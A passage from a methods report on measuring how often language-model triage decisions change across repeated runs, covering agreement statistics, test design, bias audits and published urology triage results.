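Here n_max is the number of a patient's runs that returned the most frequent level. The average for the five patients is 0.80. This measure does not reflect how the other runs are spread, so a patient with levels 2, 2, 3, 3 and one with levels 2, 2, 3, 4 both score 0.50. It also tends to be too high when there are few runs. A patient whose level is equally likely to be 2 or 3 on each run scores 0.69 on average over four runs, and the score approaches 0.50 only after many more runs.

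Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset-Level Metrics Attenuate Non-Determinism*, define "flip rate" as one minus modal consistency. Their study covers diffusion language models, which write by repeatedly filling in masked words, and compares different settings instead of repeated runs. By their formula, the five patients have a flip rate of 20% instead of 60%, so flip rates from two papers are comparable only if the formulas match.

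The earlier formula for the chance that two runs disagree used the model's probabilities. A tester who has only the outputs can calculate this pairwise disagreement by counting pairs of runs:

d = 1 − Σ_k n_k(n_k − 1) / (N(N − 1))

Here n_k is the number of the patient's runs that returned level k. For patient B, three runs returned level 2 and one returned level 3, so d = 1 − (3 × 2 + 1 × 0)/12 = 0.50. The average over the five patients is 0.33, so two runs of a randomly chosen patient disagree a third of the time.

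Unlike the flip rate and modal consistency, pairwise disagreement has the same expected value whether the tester uses four runs or forty. But an average of 0.10 could mean that every patient has a 10% chance of getting different decisions in two runs, or that a fifth of the patients get either of two decisions with equal probability and the rest always get the same one. A hospital should look at the patients' individual values as well as the average, because in the second case it could send the unstable fifth to a nurse.

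Entropy measures how widely the runs are spread over the levels:

H = −Σ_k p_k log₂ p_k

Here p_k is the share of the patient's runs that returned level k. Entropy is 0 if all runs agree, 1 bit if they split evenly between two levels, and 2.32 bits if they split evenly among all five. Both entropy and pairwise disagreement distinguish the patient with levels 2, 2, 3, 3 (1 bit) from the one with 2, 2, 3, 4 (1.5 bits), but pairwise disagreement is easier to explain to a hospital board. Entropy also tends to be too low in tests with few runs. For example, the coin-toss patient averages 0.78 bits over four runs instead of 1.

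### Why stable accuracy isn't enough

A model's overall accuracy can stay almost constant while many individual answers change, because gains on some cases cancel losses on others. In *EUREKA*, Balachandran, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran 150 geometry questions three times at temperature 0. GPT-4 Turbo's outcome changed on 19.3% of the questions, but its average accuracy had a standard error of only 1.74 percentage points.

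Scoring each answer only as correct, incorrect or invalid misses changes from one wrong answer to another. Atil and colleagues ran GPT-4o ten times on a set of college mathematics questions. It was right every time on 44% of the questions and right at least once on 88%, so it switched between right and wrong on 44%. But its answer changed on 50% of the questions, so on the other 6% it must have switched only between wrong answers. In triage, a patient who needs level 1 could get level 2 in one run and level 4 in the next. Both are wrong, but level 4 is much more dangerous.

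These two accuracy figures are worth adapting to triage when the correct levels are known. A hospital could report the share of patients the model under-triages in every run and the share it under-triages in at least one run.

### Correcting for agreement by chance

If a model assigns level 3 to nearly everyone, two runs will usually agree even if the model ignores the patients' notes. Fleiss' kappa adjusts for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement that chance would produce:

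κ = (P − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P is the average share of pairs of runs that agree, which is one minus the mean pairwise disagreement. P_e is the sum of the squares of each level's share of all outputs. For the five patients:

- P = 1 − 0.333 = 0.667.
- The 20 outputs include 5 at level 2, 10 at level 3, 4 at level 4 and 1 at level 5, which are shares of 0.25, 0.50, 0.20 and 0.05.
- P_e = 0.0625 + 0.25 + 0.04 + 0.0025 = 0.355.
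- κ = (0.667 − 0.355) / (1 − 0.355) = 0.48.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

Because P_e depends on the mix of levels, the same amount of flipping can produce very different kappas. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, illustrate this with two vets who judged the left eyes of 60 dogs to decide which were fit for breeding. The vets agreed on 53 dogs (88%), but kappa was only 0.18, because 52 of those 53 were "yes". When the researchers rebalanced the data so that the 53 agreements were 27 "yes" and 26 "no", kappa rose to 0.77. (They used Cohen's kappa, a similar measure for exactly two raters.)

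The effect is large in triage too. Suppose three hospitals each run 100 patients' cases through a model twice, and in each hospital four patients are labeled "emergency" in one run and "not emergency" in the other.

| Emergency in both runs | Not an emergency in either run | Flips | Agreement | Fleiss' kappa | Agreement on "emergency" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 48 | 4 | 96% | 0.92 | 96% |
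| 1 | 95 | 4 | 96% | 0.31 | 33% |
| 0 | 96 | 4 | 96% | −0.02 | 0% |

The low kappas point to a real problem that the agreement rate obscures. In the third hospital, the agreement rate was 96%, yet the model never called the same patient an emergency twice. But a hospital can't use kappa to compare two models tested on different patients, because the difference in kappa may come entirely from the mix of patients.

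The last column separates the two effects. It uses a formula that Kowalska and colleagues recommend reporting beside kappa:

agreement on a category = 2a / (2a + b)

Here a is the number of patients who got the category in both runs, and b is the number who got it in only one. In the second hospital this is 2/(2 + 4), or 33%, so if one run returns "emergency", the chance that the other does too is one in three. For the dogs, agreement was 94% on "yes" and 22% on "no". PABAK, another adjustment, is twice the agreement rate minus one. It would be 0.92 in all three hospitals, so it adds no information beyond the agreement rate.

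People often label kappas with words such as "moderate" or "excellent". The kappa of 0.18 for the dogs is "slight" on one common scale and "poor" on two others. Kowalska and colleagues call the cut-offs somewhat arbitrary, and none of these scales accounts for what happens to a patient after a flip.

### Giving larger changes more weight

Fleiss' kappa ignores the order of the levels, so E's jump from 3 to 5 counts the same as B's change from 2 to 3. Weighted kappa gives larger disagreements a larger penalty. For two runs, the formula is:

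κ_w = 1 − (average penalty observed / average penalty expected by chance)

The penalty is often the square of the difference in levels, so it is 1 for a one-level change and 4 for a two-level change. The expected penalty comes from pairing every level in the first run with every level in the second.

In the five-patient example, runs 1 and 2 differ only for C, who moves from level 2 to level 3. Runs 1 and 3 differ only for E, who moves from level 3 to level 5. Without weights, Cohen's kappa is 0.69 for runs 1 and 2 and 0.72 for runs 1 and 3. With squared penalties, the values are 0.80 and 0.62. The weighted figures therefore make runs 1 and 2 look more consistent than runs 1 and 3, although the change in level could send C to the waiting room and may have no effect on E.

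Krippendorff's alpha extends this idea to any number of runs:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average penalty between two runs on the same patient, and D_e is the average penalty between any two of the 20 outputs. Alpha suits repeated runs better than weighted kappa because runs of an unchanged system are interchangeable, while weighted kappa is designed for two raters with their own rating habits.

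Alpha depends on the penalty assigned to each change. If every change has a penalty of 1, alpha is 0.51 for the five patients. If the penalty is the squared difference, alpha is 0.54, and E accounts for 12 of the 19 penalty points.

The version of alpha for ordinal data gives 0.63. It calculates the distance between two levels by adding the number of outputs between them to half the number at each of the two levels, and its penalty for a change is the square of that distance. The distance from level 2 to level 3 is 5/2 + 10/2 = 7.5, and from level 3 to level 5 it is 10/2 + 4 + 1/2 = 9.5. It therefore penalizes E's jump only about 1.6 times as much as B's change, because the model rarely used levels 4 and 5. This makes little sense for triage, where the danger of a change doesn't depend on how many other patients got each level. A hospital that uses alpha should choose the penalties itself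 and report them.

Like any average, alpha can also hide one very unstable case. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three models mark 15 answers to the Thai bar exam three times each at temperature 0. Alpha was 0.998 for Claude 4.6 Opus, 0.945 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.877 for GPT-5.4 Pro. The standard deviation of GPT-5.4 Pro's repeated marks averaged 0.39 per answer but was 1.16 for one answer.

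Alpha has an advantage when some runs fail to return a valid level. Fleiss' kappa requires the same number of outputs for every patient, so the tester has to drop any patient with a missing run. Alpha can include any patient with at least two outputs. In *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016) deleted half of the ratings at random from three simulated datasets. On average, alpha stayed within 1% of its true value, while Fleiss' kappa was more than 20% too low. A model's failures may not be random, though. If the model refuses or runs out of tokens mostly on difficult patients, alpha will overstate its stability, so the hospital should report the number of failed runs separately.

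For confidence intervals, Zapf and colleagues recommend a bootstrap that draws whole patients at random, with replacement, and recalculates the measure each time. This keeps each patient's runs together, which is important. When they tried Krippendorff's own procedure, which doesn't do this, the 95% confidence intervals typically contained the true value only about 60% of the time.

### Counting the patients whose action changes

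The measure closest to what happens to patients is the share whose runs fall on both sides of an action threshold:

action flip rate = patients with runs on both sides of the threshold / all patients

If the hospital treats levels 1 and 2 immediately and lets the other levels wait, the action changes between runs only for B and C, so the rate is 40%. E has the largest jump in the table, but would wait in all four runs. If the hospital also sent levels 4 and 5 to a separate clinic, the action would change for E too, and the rate would rise to 60% even though the model's outputs were the same.

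This is still a flip rate, so it rises with the number of runs. A tester can avoid that by replacing each level with its action and recalculating pairwise disagreement. The disagreement is then 0.50 for B, 0.67 for C, and zero for the others. The average is 0.23, so two runs would send a randomly chosen patient to different places 23% of the time.

Kappa falls from 0.48 to 0.38 when it is recalculated on the actions. *Inter-Rater Reliability of Collateral Status Assessment Based on CT Angiography* notes that fewer categories usually mean a higher kappa. But here it falls because three of the five patients now get "wait" in every run, which increases the agreement expected by chance.

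For a triage system, the most useful things to report are probably the action flip rate with N, the pairwise disagreement on actions, and a list of the patients whose results changed, with the levels they were given. A clinician can judge from the list whether each change was dangerous, which none of the measures can show because they don't include the level the patient needed.

### Exact match and embedding similarity

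The simplest measure for free text is exact match, the share of cases in which all N texts are identical. It requires no judgment about meaning, so it is a good test of whether a server is deterministic. But a missing comma counts as a failure, so exact match is nearly useless for judging whether advice is stable.

Embedding similarity is the average cosine between the vectors of every pair of texts. It isn't comparable with a share of matching levels, as the 0.85 and 0.96 from the triage tools showed.

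Shyr and colleagues base one of their two repeatability scores on this average. They removed filler words such as "the" and turned each answer into a vector with an embedding model trained on clinical text. Semantic repeatability is the mean cosine over all 4,950 pairs among a prompt's 100 runs on one case, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1:

S = (mean cosine + 1) / 2

The rescaling makes scores look higher. A mean cosine of 0.60 becomes 0.80, and a score falls below 0.50 only if the mean cosine is negative, which is unusual.

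Their other score, internal repeatability, uses the model's token probabilities. At each position in the text, they calculate the entropy over the 30 most likely tokens. They average this over all positions and all runs to get H̄, and then rescale it:

R = 1 − H̄ / log₂ 30

Despite its name, this score measures the model's average certainty about each token, not whether runs agree with each other. Suppose a 200-token answer has 199 tokens that are certain and one, the triage level, that is equally likely to be 2 or 3. That token has an entropy of 1 bit, so H̄ is 1/200 and R is 0.999, even though two runs would return different levels half the time.

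To measure reproducibility, Shyr and colleagues compared the five prompts. Their semantic score averages the 100 vectors for each prompt and then takes the cosines between the averages. If every prompt gave one diagnosis in half of its runs and another in the rest, the averages would match and the score would be almost perfect. The internal score compares the prompts' average entropies, so two prompts could lead to different diagnoses with equal certainty and still score 1.

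The scores varied with the model, the prompt and the type of case. ChatGPT-4's answers had higher semantic repeatability when the prompt asked for Bayesian reasoning, which starts from a prior probability and updates it with each finding. Prompts made less difference for the real rare-disease cases than for the exam questions. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, had the highest semantic reproducibility on both sets. Shyr and colleagues suggest that small models may be less able to overfit to a prompt's details. Another possibility is that a weak model gives similar, generic answers whatever the prompt.

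The finding that stability didn't correlate with accuracy comes only from testing ChatGPT-4 on the exam questions. For four of the five prompts, repeatability didn't differ significantly between the questions the model got right and those it got wrong. For the fifth, which asked for intuitive reasoning from symptoms and signs, internal repeatability was higher when the diagnosis was correct (p < 0.001). Reproducibility wasn't significantly related to accuracy.

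### Grouping answers by meaning

Instead of scoring how close two texts are, a tester can sort them into groups that mean the same thing and then use the measures for categories. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, do this in three steps:

1. They sample several answers to the same question, usually ten.
2. They put two answers in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. A language model, GPT-3.5 in most of their tests, judges this.
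3. They calculate the entropy over the groups:

SE = −Σ_c P(c) log P(c)

P(c) is the probability that an answer belongs to group c. The full version calculates P(c) from the model's token probabilities. The discrete version is for services that don't report those probabilities, and it uses the share of sampled answers in the group instead. Its formula is therefore the same as the one for the entropy of triage levels.

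Semantic entropy was better than entropy over wording at predicting which answers were wrong. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, semantic entropy averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of models and tasks, and entropy over wording averaged 0.69. Atil and colleagues found that more accurate models tended to give more consistent answers, at least when the prompt included worked examples.

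Both results seem to conflict with those of Shyr and colleagues, but the three studies measured different things. Farquhar and colleagues and Atil and colleagues counted changes in the answer itself, whereas the average cosine similarity used by Shyr and colleagues also reflects wording unrelated to the diagnosis. Atil and colleagues also compared whole models and tasks, not individual cases. A lack of correlation between stability and accuracy may therefore be partly due to the chosen score.

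Like any measure of stability, semantic entropy misses errors that the model repeats every time. It also has limits of its own:

- The groups can be too fine. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, "1998" and "1 October 1998" ended up in different groups, although the difference probably didn't matter to the person asking.
- It works best on sentences that make a single claim. For biographies, they had to split each text into separate claims, generate questions about each claim, and sample new answers to those questions.
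- They sampled at temperature 1 to measure the model's uncertainty. To measure how a deployed system varies, a hospital has to use the system's own settings.
- A small sample misses rare meanings. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, found that the discrete version is too low on average at the usual ten answers.

McCabe and colleagues adapt a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they haven't yet seen. If n answers contain k meanings, and f of them appear only once, one estimate of the true number of meanings is kn/(n − f). For example, ten answers with five meanings, four of which appear once, give an estimate of 50/6, or about eight. A correction based on this idea cut the mean squared error of semantic entropy by more than half for each of the five models they tested on biomedical questions.

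### Comparing text and category by action

To test whether a model's prose is less stable than its categories, a tester must measure both in the same unit. For triage, the best unit is the recommended action. The tester extracts the action from each text, converts each triage level into an action using the hospital's own thresholds, and applies the same formula to both sets of actions.

Suppose patient C, whose heart rate is 102, gets these four answers in free text:

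- "She should see a doctor right away."
- "She should see a doctor right away, since her heart rate is 102."
- "She can safely wait her turn."
- "It is safe for her to wait her turn."

By exact match, all four answers differ. Grouping them by entailment gives three groups, with an entropy of 1.5 bits. The first two answers are in separate groups because the second entails the first, but the first doesn't mention a heart rate and so doesn't entail the second. The extracted actions are "now", "now", "wait" and "wait", so their entropy is 1 bit and their pairwise disagreement is 0.67. Patient C's levels have the same entropy and pairwise disagreement, so for this patient the action in the prose is as unstable as the category.

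Extracting a recommendation from free text requires a reader, whose mistakes can look like changes in the model's advice. If there are two possible actions and the reader misjudges 5% of texts at random, two texts that recommend the same action will appear to disagree 9.5% of the time (2 × 0.05 × 0.95). In another test, Balachandran and colleagues traced apparent variation in Mistral Large's results to GPT-4, the model they used to score its texts. A tester can measure this effect by having the reader judge the same texts twice. The reader shouldn't see the triage level or the other runs.

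A program that extracts the action can also create false agreement. In the software Khatchadourian tested, the program recorded the last option on the list whenever it couldn't find a valid decision in an agent's output. The records don't show which decisions were defaults, so some of the measured agreement may have come from the program. A triage tool that recorded level 3 after every failure would make a patient with four unreadable answers look like patient A. The tester should give separate codes to unreadable answers, texts that recommend no action, and texts that make the action depend on missing information.

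If the system can act on its own, the tester should also compare its actions across runs, because the recorded decision can be the same every time while the actions differ. In one of Khatchadourian's cases, a record with a negative trade price, Claude Sonnet 4 decided on "quarantine" in all three runs, but it called a tool that escalates the case to a person only in the first.

A measure based only on the extracted action ignores the rest of the text, so it would not detect that a summary left out a raised heart rate. A hospital whose staff rely on the prose could list the facts that each patient's summary must contain, mark each fact as present or absent in every run, and calculate a flip rate for each one.

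## Designing the repeated-run test

A repeated-run test sends the same cases to an unchanged system many times and counts how often the action changes. The hospital should write down its plan before the first run, because someone who has already seen the results can usually find a rule that makes them look better.

### Fixing the configuration

The tester first freezes the configuration and records it. The record should include the exact prompt and the output length limit, along with the details that Pape and colleagues recommend. Suzuki also saved every response with its headers and time, and noted each setting that a provider rejected. Testing all 14 commercial deployments cost about $1,291.

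Details such as temperature are hard to reconstruct later. In *Simulating Lay Health-Seeking Behavior with LLM Personas and Illness Vignettes*, Harada (2026) had a model play sick people deciding what to do. Harada didn't keep the request logs from the first experiments, so nobody can confirm what temperature those experiments used.

### Typical and borderline cases

Since a stability test doesn't need the correct level for each patient, the hospital can take unlabeled cases from its own records.

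The test needs two sets of cases. A random sample of recent arrivals, including the easy ones, shows how often the action would change in ordinary use. A set of borderline patients, like the 34-year-old woman with a heart rate of 102, shows what happens near an action threshold. The tester should pick the borderline patients from their notes, for example because a vital sign is barely out of range or because two nurses disagreed. Picking patients because the model's action changed in an earlier test would inflate the measured rate of change.

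Typical and borderline patients should have separate rows in the report. If the model's decision changes between runs for 6 of 300 typical patients (2%) and 30 of 100 borderline patients (30%), the combined rate of 9% doesn't describe either group.

A sample can also be unrepresentative by design. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026), an audit of gender bias in ESI assignment, balanced its sample across levels, so Level 1 made up 16.8% of the sample but only 5.9% of the hospital's patients. A hospital that samples this way has to weight each level's flip rate by its share of real arrivals before quoting an overall figure.

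### How many runs

Suppose a patient gets one of two levels, and the less common one comes up in a share q of runs. The chance that N runs reveal a flip is:

P(flip) = 1 − (1 − q)^N − q^N

For q = 10% and five runs, this is 1 − 0.59049 − 0.00001, or 41%.

| Share of runs with the less common level | 2 runs | 5 runs | 10 runs | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 5% | 10% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
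| 10% | 18% | 41% | 65% | 88% |
| 30% | 42% | 83% | 97% | over 99% |

For the patient whose level has a 10% chance of flipping on each run, it takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a flip. Suzuki calculates that five matching runs rule out only flip rates above 45% per run. Even if two levels were equally likely, all five runs would match one time in 16, since they could match on either level.

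Harada treats three runs as a quick check for gross instability and recommends at least ten to learn how reliable the result is for a particular case.

The hospital should choose N in advance instead of stopping when the flip rate seems to have settled. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), which audits its own methods, describes a flawed stopping rule. A test passed if, from some point on, its running average stayed close to the average of all runs. Every test passed, because the last running average is the average of all runs.

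### How many cases

If none of 70 patients flips, the true flip rate could still be above zero. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the rate s at which 70 patients without a flip would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − s)^70 = 0.05, so s = 4.2%

A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of patients. With 300 patients and no flips, the limit is 1%.

The 4.2% limit applies only to the same test with the same number of runs. If every patient with an unstable level had a 10% chance of getting the less common level in each run, five runs would show a flip in only 41% of them. As many as 10% of patients (4.2%/0.41) could then have unstable levels even though none of the 70 flipped.

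It also assumes that the cases are independent. Suzuki's 70 prompts came from only 49 combinations of device and requirement, some of which appeared in prompts of different lengths. Counting each combination once raises the limit to 5.9%.

With a fixed total number of runs, more runs per patient means fewer patients. Suppose a fifth of patients get one decision in 90% of runs and another in 10%, while the rest always get the same decision. Two runs on the same patient would then disagree 3.6% of the time on average. With 1,000 runs, testing 500 patients twice estimates this rate with a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points, compared with about 1.2 points for testing 50 patients 20 times. But two runs per patient would identify only 18% of the unstable patients, while 20 would identify 88%.

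A reasonable plan is therefore to run the model a few times on each of many typical patients and many times on each of a smaller number of borderline patients. For example, 5 runs on each of 300 typical patients and 30 runs on each of 60 borderline patients would total 3,300 runs.

### Why runs of one case are not separate cases

Running a model five times on each of 99 patients gives 495 outputs from only 99 patients. If the model's answer for one patient is uncertain, all five of that patient's runs reflect the same uncertainty. Miller (2024) warns in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that a standard error calculated by pooling all the answers is wrong for this reason.

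The design effect measures how much pooling understates the variance:

design effect = 1 + (N − 1)ρ

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike the runs of one case are. An extra run is as informative as a new case when ρ = 0 and adds no information when ρ = 1.

In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. The median ρ was 0.744, so the design effect was 1 + 4 × 0.744, or about 4, and each model's 495 runs were equivalent to about 125 independent ones. A confidence interval from the pooled runs was about half as wide as it should have been for predicting performance on new problems. For describing performance on the same 99 problems, it was about twice as wide as it should have been, because it treated lasting differences in difficulty as random variation.

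These figures are for accuracy, so a hospital's ρ for triage levels will differ. Mistaking repeated results for independent observations is even easier with disagreement, since five runs on each of 300 patients form 3,000 pairs, and the ten pairs from each patient aren't independent.

The bootstrap that Zapf and colleagues recommend avoids the problem because it draws whole patients with replacement. The tester repeats the draw about 2,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval.

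In the earlier example with patients A to E, one draw might be B, B, D, A and E. The average pairwise disagreement in that sample is 0.30, compared with 0.33 in the original. *evalci* (2026) describes a free Python library that does this kind of resampling. If several cases come from one patient, or are versions of one invented scenario, the tester should draw whole patients or scenarios instead of individual cases.

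The method doesn't work if no case flips, because every resample then gives zero, so the tester should use the upper limit from the previous calculation instead. The method is also unreliable with few cases. *GYROval* (2026) cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups for a related method, and reports that with 11 to 20 groups, tests meant to have a 5% false-alarm rate have a rate of 8 to 12%.

To compare two systems, the hospital should run the same patients through both and resample the per-patient differences. Patients who are difficult for one system are often difficult for the other, so this usually gives a narrower interval than using separate samples of patients.

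Zhou and colleagues recommend starting with a pilot of two or three runs, then using most of the remaining budget for new cases. In their data, even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the median model's interval for accuracy by only 14%. Harada suggests giving extra runs to the most variable groups of cases. If a hospital does this, it should calculate the overall flip rate from the original runs only, because extra runs give the model's decision about a patient more chances to flip.

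### Spreading the runs over days and server loads

The test should run every patient once, in random order, before starting the second round, so that a temporary fault affects one run of many patients instead of all the runs of a few. The rounds should cover several days and both quiet and busy hours, because some changes appear only between days, as with Gemini 3.8 Flash. A hospital with its own server can also vary the load itself by sending requests one at a time in some rounds and at its expected peak rate in others.

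It is unclear how much the hour or weekday of a run matters. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) asked a dated snapshot of GPT-4o the same physics question ten times every three hours for almost three months. They attribute about 20% of the variation in its average score to daily and weekly rhythms, and advise testers to spread runs evenly over at least a full week.

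Their evidence for these rhythms is weak. They checked about 88 frequencies, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. Six looked significant, but about four would by chance alone. They also used only one question and had no local model for comparison. *Agents of Discovery* (2025), a study of AI agents analyzing physics data, found little change in GPT-4.1's average results over five days, though it reports faster responses at the weekend.

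Spreading the runs over a week takes almost no extra work. The tester should report disagreement between same-day runs separately from disagreement between runs on different days, so that unannounced model updates are easier to spot.

### Keeping the sessions independent

Each run should be a new request that contains only the instructions and one patient. If an earlier answer is still in the conversation, the model may copy it, and the runs will then look more stable than they are.

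This happened in Harada's pilot. Gemini 2.5 Flash played a fictional person with an illness and chose one of ten actions, from waiting at home to calling an ambulance. To find out whether the format of the prompt mattered, Harada described each person both in a short paragraph and in a list of attributes. The two formats never led to different actions in any of 40 combinations of person and illness. But the model had answered both prompts in one shared response, so its first answer was part of the input for its second. (Harada calls this a batch, but it has nothing to do with how servers group requests.)

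The pilot's modal consistency also suggests that the answers weren't independent. It averaged 0.617 over three runs, which means that two runs of the same prompt disagreed at least 57% of the time. With that much variation, independent answers to two different prompts would have been very unlikely to match 40 times out of 40.

Harada then compared the two formats three times, running them separately on 24 combinations each time. The formats led to different actions in 0%, 8.3% and 45.8% of the combinations. Chance variation is very unlikely to explain so wide a spread (p < 0.001). A tester who ran the comparison only once could have concluded that the formats always led to the same action, or that they led to different actions almost half the time.

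Harada's first version, from February 2026, also reports that the format changed the action in 2 of 24 mild cases and 10 of 24 cases with warning signs of an emergency. Each figure appears to come from a single session. The rate had varied from 0% to 46% between sessions on the same cases, so the difference between the two groups may have little to do with severity.

After reviewers raised concerns, Harada repeated the comparison, this time sending one request per combination, recording the settings, and doing 8 to 10 runs. The formats now disagreed 79 to 82% of the time. But even at temperature 0 with a fixed seed, the most common action accounted for only 53 to 57% of runs. Two runs of the same format would often have disagreed too, so the format can't explain all of the disagreement.

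Repeated runs and changes in prompt wording need separate tests. In *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models*, results from odd and even repeats of the same prompts correlated at 0.98, while those from different wordings correlated at 0.53 on average.

The tester should also switch off any cache that returns stored answers, because such a cache would make every run identical. Caches that only reuse the processing of the prompt are harder to avoid and probably matter less. Suzuki found no link between these caches and variation between runs through OpenAI's routes, but did find one through the Gemini API.

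### Deciding beforehand how failures count

Some runs will return no usable category. If the request never reached the model, for instance because of a billing problem, the tester can log the failure and send the request again. If the model refused, ran out of tokens or returned something the software couldn't read, the failure is a result and should stay in the data.

If the live system retries automatically, the test should retry the same number of times and count the attempts. In an emergency department, each retry could delay a patient's triage. Young and Matthews ended up with only 5 unreadable outputs out of 374,275 in their main test, but in one of their smaller tests, Gemini 3 Flash failed 13,035 times before retries produced the missing outputs.

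Dropping failed runs tends to make a system look better than it is. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, 70 of 627 planned outputs were missing, and a model that had failed on a prompt was more likely to fail on it again. The remaining data therefore favored models that usually finished.

Suzuki counted an unreadable response as different from every other run. Under this rule, a patient with four level 2s and one refusal has flipped, which seems right. But five refusals also count as five different outputs, even if the software would have sent the patient to a nurse every time. For triage, it makes more sense to record each unreadable response as the action the software takes when it gets no level, and to report the number of unreadable responses separately.

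### Measuring the noise level in a test for gender bias

To check a model for bias, a tester can change the patient's gender in each note, leave the clinical details alone, and count how often the triage level changes. Some levels would change even if the notes stayed the same, so the tester also needs to run the unchanged notes repeatedly to measure this noise.

Young and Matthews made 9,346 pairs of notes from a Boston hospital's records, changing the gender and first name within each pair. They gave the pairs to five models at temperature 0, and the level changed in 9.9 to 43.8% of pairs, depending on the model. To measure how much the level varies between identical runs, they also ran 500 unchanged sets of notes twice through Gemini 3 Flash. The level differed in 2 of the 499 usable pairs, or 0.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.05 to 1.4%. Even at 1.4%, this variation would explain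 only about 130 of the 1,098 pairs in which Gemini's level changed.

However, the repeated runs went through OpenRouter, while the main test of Gemini went through Ollama Cloud. Young and Matthews acknowledge that the noise could differ between the two services. They also didn't repeat unchanged notes with the other four models.

Another part of their study gives some idea of the noise on the main servers. They removed the name, age and gender from both versions of each patient's notes, which should have made the versions identical. A difference in level would then be ordinary variation between runs.

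| Model | Level changed after swapping name and gender | Level changed with name, age and gender removed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 63.5% |

Gemini's low rate in the last column supports the conclusion that it reacts to the name and gender. For DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron, the level changed about as often, or more often, when the notes should have been identical, so their flip rates alone don't show that they react to gender. Young and Matthews interpret the last column as the effect of hiding demographic details, not as noise. Removing those details may also have changed the amount of noise, so subtracting one column from the other wouldn't give the effect of gender.

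The direction of the changes is better evidence, because noise should favor neither gender. After the swap, DeepSeek gave the less urgent level to the female version 2.15 times as often as to the male version. With the details removed, the ratio was 1.00. DeepSeek therefore probably under-triages women relative to men, even though its overall flip rate is no higher than the noise.

The change of server may have distorted another result. Changing only the first name changed Gemini's level in 18.5% of pairs, more than changing the name and gender together (11.7%). Young and Matthews suggest that a name that matches the gender makes the model's decisions more stable. A simpler explanation is that they ran the name-only versions on OpenRouter and apparently compared them with original results from Ollama Cloud.

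A hospital can avoid these problems by running both versions of each patient several times on the same route, alternating between them. It then compares how often runs of different versions disagree with how often runs of the same version disagree. Suppose the female version gets level 2 in 60% of runs and level 3 in 40%, while the male version gets level 2 in 90% and level 3 in 10%. A female run and a male run disagree 42% of the time. Two female runs disagree 48% of the time and two male runs 18%, for an average of 33%. The change of gender accounts for only the 9 percentage points between 33% and 42%.

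## What repeated-run tests of clinical triage and other safety decisions have found

Most published repeated-run tests of triage use invented patients and run each case only two to five times, so the flip rates they report understate how many patients have a triage level that can change from run to run.

### Six chatbots on urological emergencies

Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, tested six chatbots in Chinese on 50 invented cases. Half the patients needed to go to the emergency department at once, for conditions such as testicular torsion or a severe infection. The other half had borderline versions of the same conditions and needed only an ordinary clinic visit or observation at home.

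On one day in August, the researchers pasted each case into three new conversations, with no instructions and no list of options. The chatbots answered in free text, and two urologists independently sorted the 900 answers into the three categories. They agreed almost perfectly (kappa 0.99), and a third expert settled the few disagreements, so misread answers can explain very few of the changes between runs.

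| Chatbot | Same category in all three runs | Cases that changed, of 50 | Changes that crossed the emergency line | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Afu (AQ) | 96% | 2 | 1 | 88.7% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 94% | 3 | 0, 2 or 3 | 91.3% |
| Qwen 3.8-MAX | 92% | 4 | 0 | 94.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 90% | 5 | 0 | 91.3% |
| Kimi 3.0 | 84% | 8 | 2 | 88.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78% | 11 | 2 or 3 | 80.7% |

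The fourth column follows from the number of times each chatbot recommended the emergency department when it wasn't needed or failed to recommend it when it was. For ChatGPT and Claude, more than one such number is consistent with the totals. Of the 33 changes in the table, only 5 to 9 were between the emergency department and a less urgent option, and the rest were between a clinic visit and staying at home.

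Cai and colleagues also did a worst-run analysis, which counts an emergency as missed if any of the three runs sent the patient somewhere other than emergency care. Kimi missed 1 of the 25 emergencies and Claude missed 3. Claude gave 5 wrong answers out of 75, all for those three patients, so at least two of them got the right advice in another run. With only one run per case, fewer than two of the three misses would have appeared on average.

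The other four chatbots missed no emergencies. But the test included only 25, so the true share of emergency patients they would miss in at least one of three runs could still be as high as 11%.

One of Claude's wrong answers concerned a 58-year-old man with diabetes, a low fever, and numbness and swelling between the legs. The urologists suspected early Fournier gangrene, a fast-spreading infection that needs surgery. Claude attributed the numbness partly to diabetic nerve damage and recommended a routine visit that day or the next. It advised going to the emergency department only if his temperature passed 38.5 °C, the swelling spread or he developed substantial pain. As in the ketoacidosis cases, the category leaves out the conditions attached to the advice, but here the urologists judged those conditions unsafe.

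AQ was the most stable chatbot but not the most accurate. It gave 17 wrong answers, and on four or five cases it must have given the same wrong category all three times. Qwen was the most accurate but changed its category on twice as many cases as AQ. No difference in accuracy between any two chatbots was statistically significant.

### Twenty-three models on rheumatology referrals

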